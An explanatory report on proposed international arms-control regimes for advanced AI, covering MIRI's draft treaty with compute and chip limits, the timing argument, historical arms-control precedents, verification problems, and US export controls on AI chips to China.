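# Timing and leverage of international arms-control regimes for advanced AI

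## What would an arms-control regime for advanced AI do, and why might timing decide its success?

In arms control, states agree to limit a weapon, or a technology that could become one, and check that the others comply. The rules, inspections and penalties together make up a regime. Researchers have proposed such regimes for advanced AI, meaning AI at or beyond the current frontier and so powerful that states might want to limit its development or spread. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its makers might lose control of it, which at worst could cause human extinction, or one government might keep control of it and use it to dominate the others. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,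 cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task.

If a group of states wanted an arms-control regime for advanced AI and a powerful state refused to join, diplomacy and trade measures might get it to join if the others started early. According to the timing argument, those tools would stop working once AI systems do most of the work of developing better AI systems and a superpower thinks it can gain an overwhelming lead. After that, only harsher measures would have any effect.

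### Training, inference and computation

Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. This first stage is called pre-training, and any later round of adjustment is called post-training. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

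Training and inference both use AI chips, specialised processors usually compared against Nvidia's H100. In a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates, whereas inference can run on small groups of chips that hardly need to communicate. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explained that inspectors might therefore slow the links between groups of chips, making big training runs impractical while allowing inference to continue. He added that better methods of training across scattered chips could make this approach ineffective.

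The standard measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary arithmetic steps, it uses. A compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of FLOP used to train a model.

### Non-proliferation, a cap and a halt

Proposals to "limit" AI can differ greatly in what they require of the leading countries. Non-proliferation stops more actors from acquiring a capability but lets those who have it keep it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the nuclear powers kept their weapons and, in return, everyone else got access to nuclear energy. A cap lets all parties continue up to a fixed quantity, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did with the displacement of warships. A halt stops all parties, including the leaders, from advancing further.

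The difference between non-proliferation and a halt matters a good deal for timing. Leading states have good reason to support non-proliferation because it protects their lead, but they would have to give up the most under a halt.

### One worked-out regime

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their draft treaty of November 2025 has fifteen articles. It combines a halt for members with non-proliferation towards everyone else, and defines both with numerical caps. The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the caps.

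Scher and colleagues propose that states prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to report the code, the data and the expected FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. Post-training would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, which would apply to all further training of models that predate the treaty. Developers have released many of those models openly and cannot recall them, but states could still try to stop anyone from improving them much.

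These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at roughly 3×10^24 FLOP, would already have exceeded the main one. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which is five hundred times the proposed limit. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the limit would undo nearly four years of growth. Scher and colleagues, who call their figures best guesses, chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms keep increasing the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute.

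A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft treaty therefore covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025 and roughly match what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Each state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would also track new chips from factory to installation.

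The threshold of 16 chips is based on how long a cluster that size would take to complete a banned training run. Under realistic but favourable assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. This makes an undeclared cluster just under the threshold poorly suited to breaking the main ban. It is better suited to breaking the ban on post-training, because it could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, and the draft has to rely on its other safeguards to enforce that rule.

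Finding the chips gets harder as clusters shrink. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. For the smallest clusters, they rely on sales records, police work, whistleblowers and companies' general tendency to obey the law.

Inspectors would check what the chips in declared facilities are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. For suspected secret sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. An obvious weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its only initial members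 are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues also expect both governments to keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, and the draft forbids interference with this monitoring.

The limits on research are likely to be the most contentious part of the plan. Members would restrict work on more powerful or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that escape monitoring, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The plan covers research because chips are only one source of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, a pace at which any fixed computation threshold soon loses its meaning. To verify the restrictions, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track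 where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, which is a manageable number, but Scher named the verification of research as one of the plan's weak points.

The draft would let people keep using existing models and let hobbyists train small ones. It would not restrict research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and materials science, and the Technical Body could exempt activities like self-driving vehicles from the training limits. The remaining articles include escalating penalties, up to military force, and an appendix sketches how states might introduce the scheme in stages. The authors concede that the political will for it does not exist.

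### The timing argument

Scher and colleagues believe that their regime would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less so. The timing argument has four steps and concerns the will of states as well as the technology.

1. **Early pressure can be mild.** While AI research still depends on human researchers, diplomacy and trade measures can bring a reluctant state into the regime.
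2. **Automation raises the price of stopping.** Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, a state that stops gives up much more.
3. **Belief in a decisive advantage makes states accept almost any penalty.** A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. A superpower that thinks it can get one will put up with enormous temporary losses.
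4. **Coercion is then all that remains.** Only sabotage or military force can stop such a state.

All four steps affect the same comparison. Let G be what a state's leaders expect to gain by carrying on, after allowing for the dangers they see, and let P be what they expect to lose by refusing to join. The state stays out of the regime as long as G is larger than P.

Early pressure works only if P exceeds G and the states applying the pressure are willing to bear the harm it does to them. They need to control something that the holdout, the state that stays outside, cannot quickly replace. Chips are the obvious candidate, since the supply chain runs through a few firms such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. The states applying pressure also have to stay united when the holdout retaliates. How hard this is depends greatly on who the holdout is. In the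 MIRI draft, the two superpowers put pressure on everybody else. The timing argument has to cover the much harder case in which a superpower is the holdout, perhaps facing only a coalition of middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China at the frontier. If the holdout is the United States, much of the chip industry is on its side.

The step about automation needs a feedback loop. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a scenario analysis, describes a loop in which the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's advantage can only grow. According to Fudan University, the 2026 call for a pause by Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, also treated AI that develops its own successors as a turning point. For G to rise steeply, the loop must not stall on anything AI cannot speed up, such as chip supply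 or the time experiments take. The gains must also stay with the leader, which they would not if rivals could copy or steal them within weeks. Automation might lower P as well. The same analysis warns that middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automated large parts of their economies, which could happen even if AI never took over AI research.

The third step depends on leaders' beliefs, which could be wrong. They would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible and close, that their own side will get it, and that they will stay in control of the system that delivers it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of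 the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. A government that took those risks seriously would subtract them from G and might prefer an agreement. The step therefore holds only if leaders' hope of victory outweighs their fear of the technology.

The claim about coercion doesn't quite follow from the one before it. Economic measures can punish a holdout, which raises P, but they can also deny it the means to succeed, which lowers G. MIRI emphasizes denial, arguing that many of the problems outsiders pose disappear if they have no chips. Even a government willing to bear any penalty cannot train a frontier model without hardware. Coercion is therefore the only option left only if denial has failed too, presumably because the holdout already has enough chips or can make its own, and if persuasion and credible offers to stop together have also failed. Force must also be capable of stopping the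 holdout, since otherwise no option is left.

### Three things that change over time

When people say that the window for a regime is closing, they may have any of three changes in mind.

Timing might decide whether a regime succeeds partly because it affects leverage, the ability to change another state's choice by making it worse to refuse or better to join. Leverage shrinks if holdouts build their own chip industry. It could also grow for a while, because a state cut off from new chips would have fewer useful ones as its existing stock wore out and became obsolete.

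Another factor is how much states would give up by accepting the restraint required of them. Automation is supposed to increase this loss, which can grow even while the other side's leverage stays the same.

The last is the ability to verify. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI: the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, warns that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has arrived. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must police inference as well as training, and inference is much harder to police. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not yet obviously pose that problem, but far stronger ones have followed. Chips with secure built-in monitoring would help inspectors by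 allowing remote checks, and the MIRI draft estimates that these might take two to five years to develop.

The three can change independently. States might retain plenty of leverage but be unable to tell whether a rival was cheating, so even governments that wanted a halt could not trust one. Or inspectors might have excellent tools but no way to make a superpower admit them. The four-step argument is mostly about leverage and what states would give up by holding back, while Barnett's warning is largely about whether governments could still enforce a limit after deciding they wanted one, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

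## When have states agreed to limit powerful technologies?

The history of arms control offers mixed evidence that limits are easier to agree on early. If they are, we would expect states to have succeeded with new weapons and failed with those that had already proved useful. The table covers six well-known attempts and gives the number of years between the first working weapon or device and the finished text.

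| Attempt | Years to a text | Who gave up what | Substitute | How it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1 (1945–1946) | The United States would have given up its bombs, and everyone else the right to build them | None | The Soviet Union refused it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 (1945–1968) | Most members gave up the bomb; five nuclear powers kept theirs | Protection by a nuclear ally, for some | Still in force; four more states have the bomb |
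| Biological Weapons Convention | 57 (1915–1972) | All members gave up germ weapons | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | Still in force, without inspections; the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 78 (1915–1993) | All members gave up poison gas and opened chemical plants to inspectors | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Still in force, with occasional violations |
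| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 11 (1961–1972) | The two superpowers gave up nationwide missile defence | The threat of nuclear retaliation | The United States left in 2002 |
| Ban on blinding lasers | 35 (1960–1995) | Members gave up lasers designed to blind permanently | Lasers that dazzle temporarily | Still in force, and successful so far |

The counts start from the first nuclear test, the first uses of germs and poison gas in the First World War, a 1961 Soviet test that intercepted a missile warhead, and the first laser. Other starting points are defensible, since the first laser was far from being a weapon that could blind soldiers. But no reasonable choice would suggest that success depended mainly on speed. The quickest attempt failed outright, and the slowest led to a ban with inspectors that is still in force.

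### Who was ahead at the time

In March 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, American officials proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that nuclear weapons be controlled through an international agency in charge of uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) recounts that those who wrote the report unanimously rejected the alternative of national programmes under inspection, partly because they thought it ignored the rivalry between nations. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took a revised plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no state could veto. His plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first. It refused the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949, although President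 Truman had insisted that it would never develop one.

Acting as early as 1946 didn't help, because one state was already ahead. That made 1946 late by the standard of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who think what matters is whether governments know who is winning. A government that can't tell may accept limits as insurance against losing, whereas one that expects to win has less reason to.

The superpowers agreed to limit their own nuclear forces only after neither could hope to win. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) trace this history in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The United States spent the 1940s and 1950s trying to lock in its advantage, but had largely lost it by the early 1960s. Both sides then kept building until the competition itself looked dangerous, after which they signed the ABM Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the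 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). New START, the last such treaty, expired in February 2026.

That suggests two favourable periods for agreeing limits, one before anybody leads and another after nobody can gain much by leading. The second may never come for AI. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead added little, so each gave up little by accepting a cap. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that further progress in AI might stay valuable indefinitely, and that a single violation could give the violator enough power to make retaliation impossible. Political events can also create opportunities, independently of the state of the technology. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

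The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the nuclear powers' lead intact, so it avoided the problem of a leading state being reluctant to accept limits. The nuclear powers enforced the treaty on everyone else with security guarantees, threats and sometimes sanctions. Cheating also mattered less, since the tenth state to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first.

The ABM Treaty did bind the leading powers. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses it to show that a government can seek disarmament, stability and advantage in the same agreement, so the two sides need not want it for the same reason. Neither side gave up much by signing. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the missile defences of the time would have wasted a great deal of money without changing the strategic balance, and that the United States left once the technology began to look workable. Washington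 also cited the danger of missiles from smaller hostile states as a reason for leaving. Of the six cases, this one fits the timing argument best, because the restraint held for roughly as long as neither side thought it was giving up much.

### Military value and workable rules

Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre compare a much longer list of cases in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They explain success by desirability (how much states want a limit) and feasibility (whether they can make it work).

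The desirability of arms control depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and a tendency to destabilise. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons, because nothing else does what nuclear weapons do. The weapons states give up can still be useful. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) points out that even the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Most armies forgo that advantage, partly because they fear the enemy would use gas too.

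Limits on a technology are more feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few states have to agree. A rule that states can break by accident is fragile. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London.

Frontier AI does well on one of these counts, because few states can build it, but badly on desirability, because many militaries expect it to transform war. Lamberth and Scharre add that states may find it easier to ban a weapon their armed forces do not yet rely on, which favours acting early. They list blinding lasers, biological weapons and nuclear weapons in space among the successful pre-emptive limits.

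But states that write rules early have to guess how a technology will develop, and may guess wrong. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which the wording allowed. The laser ban avoids this problem by prohibiting weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power or construction. Neither approach transfers easily to AI. A compute threshold is a technical specification, like the projectile clause, so a developer may find a way to get the same result while staying below it. A rule about purpose would close that gap, but inspectors cannot determine purpose by examining chips.

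### Inspection and military secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states seldom agree to limit arms. A state could always prove its compliance by allowing inspections, and with enough inspection neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation must also account for why states so often refuse to be inspected.

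One explanation for why states often fail to agree on arms limits is that inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting side a dangerous military advantage. No deal is possible if one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow.

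Coe and Vaynman set this out in a formal model, in which one state might arm secretly and the other watches. Leaving out their small discount for delay, a deal that relies on spies and satellites alone can hold only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × D − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. D is what the cheating state gains by succeeding, compared with its outcome if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheating state expects to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

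If λ is 0.1, S is 10, D is 60 and k is 1, the temptation is 5, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 44%. Doubling the prize, D, to 120 raises the temptation to 11. The left side can never exceed 10, so the deal then fails even if detection is certain. Doubling λ instead, so that attempts succeed twice as fast, has the same effect. Perfect detection isn't enough in either case because the cheat may succeed before anyone can respond. The numbers are only illustrative, but if automated research made an AI breakthrough both quicker and more valuable, better monitoring might not be enough to preserve an agreement.

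States have resisted arms inspections that could expose other secrets. Between the world wars, the naval powers capped battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the yard. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused. The Admiralty thought the country's safety depended on hiding how low its stocks of war material had run. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ended its banned weapons programmes but still obstructed inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

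Negotiators can sometimes redesign an inspection to reveal less. During the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty instead let American inspectors monitor a single Soviet production plant, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

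Something similar might work for AI. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a threshold. To check a declaration, an inspector might want to know how many chips a facility has, how they are connected and what they are running. But this information would also reveal how fast the state could mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether the state is complying, and that let the state verify what they collected. He concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a determined government. Better AI tools can help to spot hidden training runs, but they can also extract more secrets from harmless-looking records.

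A halt of the kind MIRI proposes would make inspections somewhat less sensitive, because laboratories would have fewer new training methods to protect. But American and Chinese inspectors would be inside data centres that were still running models for armies and intelligence services.

Engineers cannot decide how much checking is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number was based on seismology. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

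### Technologies with civilian twins

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have also studied why the conflict between verification and secrecy is worse for some technologies. They look at whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspection a deal needs. They also look at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much an inspector would learn that is unrelated to the deal.

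Long-range missiles of the 1970s were easy cases for arms control because they looked different from space rockets and did only a few jobs. Nuclear technology is harder, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear sites are separate from the rest of the economy, so a government can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Navies use warships for many tasks, and an inspector might learn a lot aboard one, but warships look different from cargo vessels, so states can check from a distance. Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone and place modern biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons and space systems since about 1970 in it. Among these they find only one arms-control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system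 for checking compliance.

Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles, which by then sat in hardened silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads. Governments that want to limit AI should invest in better sensors if satellites made the agreement possible, but if the silos did, governments should try to change how developers build and house AI so that the dangerous kind stands out.

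Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail. They argue that inspectors will be unable to tell military AI from civilian AI without studying its inner workings, and that no government will allow such inspections because so many other systems will depend on AI. This argument is hard to dispute for an agreement that covers only military uses.

A limit on all large training runs would be simpler to check, because inspectors would not have to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a historical parallel in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s could have made limits on mechanised forces easy to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. But they would have lost everything that cars and lorries did for their economies, and no government would have accepted that. A ban on frontier training would likewise make checking simpler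 but sacrifice civilian benefits, and that loss would grow as the economy came to depend on better models. This is a reason to expect a blanket limit to become harder to agree on over time, even if inspectors' tools keep improving.

### Weapons without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues make the most discouraging claim about the historical record. They looked at treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

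In most of these cases, states gave up a capability when they had an alternative. The great powers gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, and British analysts judged that biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent. Armies gave up lasers that blind but kept lasers that dazzle. The 1963 test-ban treaty still allowed underground testing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the major powers gave up no weapons. The Baruch Plan failed, and it was the only one of these proposals that would have removed a decisive weapon without leaving a substitute.

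Two cases fit the finding less easily. In 1922 the naval powers capped the battleship, then the dominant weapon at sea, and the limits lasted until the mid-1930s. But the caps applied to numbers, size and guns, and the signatories kept competing in other arms. The ABM Treaty is a better test. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a limit on deployment, but the United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to develop or test missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. These major powers could accept limits on development because each could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The finding still holds if "substitute" is defined broadly enough to include a different way of achieving the same security.

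That elasticity is a weakness, because a historian looking back can find some alternative to almost any weapon. Selection is also a problem, because when states stop a technology early, nobody learns how powerful it might have become. Germ weapons may look unimportant partly because most governments stopped working on them. The record therefore shows that a halt on a decisive technology would be new, not that it would be impossible. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say it is too soon to tell which kind of regime is most feasible for AI.

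The existing models and narrow systems that the MIRI draft allows would replace some of the commercial value lost by forgoing superintelligence, but nothing would replace the decisive strategic advantage that a government might have expected from it.

### The case against counting and capping AI

Some critics think that the whole comparison with weapons is mistaken. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, call it a "category error". Arms controllers count missiles and cap them. AI, they argue, is a general-purpose capability, and the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no visible change. States compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors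 can't put a ceiling on any of these. (In a closing note, they disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument. It deserves an answer either way.)

They are right about uses but much less convincing about hardware. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and Lamberth and Scharre think that controls could work even if some chips got through, because a cheater needs so many in one place. A large training run also uses a great deal of power and, as Daley observes, can leave evidence before the model is finished. Dodge and Hochberg rely on the same facts when they propose that, instead of a treaty, the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, the tools for making them and access to them through the cloud.

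Supporters of export controls could fairly reply that denying chips is easier than enforcing a cap, because an export official has to watch only a few sellers, whereas an inspector has to know what is already inside another country. But smuggling undermines both, and they admit that current export controls fail to stop much of it. A more serious limitation is that even an accurate count of chips or FLOP becomes a poor guide to AI capability as algorithms improve, and it misses copied models entirely. The effect of better algorithms led Scher and colleagues to propose restricting research as well as chips.

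They also object that China would cheat. They argue that American courts and companies would enforce a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, and that China wants one because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. In a separate paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

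Part of this is well founded. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to be easier to watch, and found that American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage to the Soviet Union. Secret violations would probably be discovered sooner in California than in China. But history suggests that inspections make a difference. The Soviet Union's huge germ-weapons programme broke a treaty that had no inspections. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014.

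The Treaty of Versailles points to another weakness, which is enforcement. British and French officials believed that Allied supervision of German disarmament had worked while it lasted. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the other powers later knew Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to respond, so even a perfect count of German tanks would not have led them to act.

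## How much economic leverage exists now, and how long will it last?

Countries usually respond to arms-control violations with economic pressure when they don't want to fight over them. For AI, the most direct form of pressure is to stop selling chips to the violator. The United States has done this to China since 2022, but its goal was to stay ahead of China rather than to get both countries to accept a limit on AI.

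### Who can block each step

Chipmaking begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so the Dutch government can block this step by refusing export licences. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that ASML has restricted sales of its high-end machines to China. Japan and the United States can also block chipmaking, because their companies make much of the other equipment a chip factory needs.

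TSMC fabricates Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, whose government could stop their export. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older machines that print each fine layer in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-produced chips at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data. South Korea can block most of the supply because two of the three big makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean. The third, Micron, is American. HBM is currently China's worst shortage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

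The United States controls chip design, since Nvidia, AMD and Google are American and most developers write their programs for Nvidia's software. It also claims authority over factories abroad, including those of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Under its foreign direct product rule, a foreign company that uses American tools or software may need an American licence to make restricted chips for a Chinese customer.

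The last step is the data centre, where the host country can decide who uses the chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China's at over 24, counting all kinds of computing. The difference is larger for AI alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 machines, found that the United States had about 75% of their combined computing performance and China 15%.

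Restricting chip supplies therefore gives much more leverage over China than over the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle cut off American companies, and a coalition of middle powers would need them to do so to put pressure on the United States. But these countries would be defying the state whose technology their factories use, and Epoch AI found that five American companies already held around 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025.

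China has some leverage of its own. It controls many of the raw materials that chipmakers need, and it has already used that control as leverage. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart shipments of those materials. New data centres also need transformers to get electricity, and American power companies import some of theirs from China, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

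### What the export controls have achieved

The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022, and has been closing gaps in its controls since. The 2022 rule applied only to chips with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links. In October 2023, US officials replaced the link-speed test with one for computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that passed the new test. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July, and China then restricted imports of it.

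Smugglers have supplied China with a large share of the chips that export controls were meant to keep out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips totalled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all China's AI computing power. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to other buyers, then allows for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume a typical dealer handles. The true figure could be anywhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

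Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a discrepancy that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes to smuggled chips.

A restriction is also weaker if the target expects it. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on it took effect. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Many of the Huawei chips cited as evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency contain these foreign parts. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026, so China's own capacity will soon be easier to judge.

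Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported American chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as apparently lawful under the rules as officials then enforced them. Since 19 November 2026, a new American rule has required suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, roughly 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

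It is too soon to measure the rule's effects. Officials will judge applications case by case, so they could approve almost none of them or nearly all of them. The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the same officials used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for new powers over it.

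China's largest data centres show the effect of the earlier controls. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds Huawei chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They based the estimate on how much power the buildings could use, which they worked out by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images. Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates another site's capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about 11% of Colossus 2.

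*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would invest roughly $764 billion in 2026, against about $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Some of this gap exists because export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the chips they want, but American companies would presumably be spending more even without the controls.

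The United States leads China by much less in models than in hardware. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind (figures from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of the study). One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Heffernan reports the think tank's estimate that the lead would be about 13 months without distillation. China denies that its companies distil American models improperly.

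Some evidence suggests that the controls have delayed particular models. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

### How long China would need to supply itself

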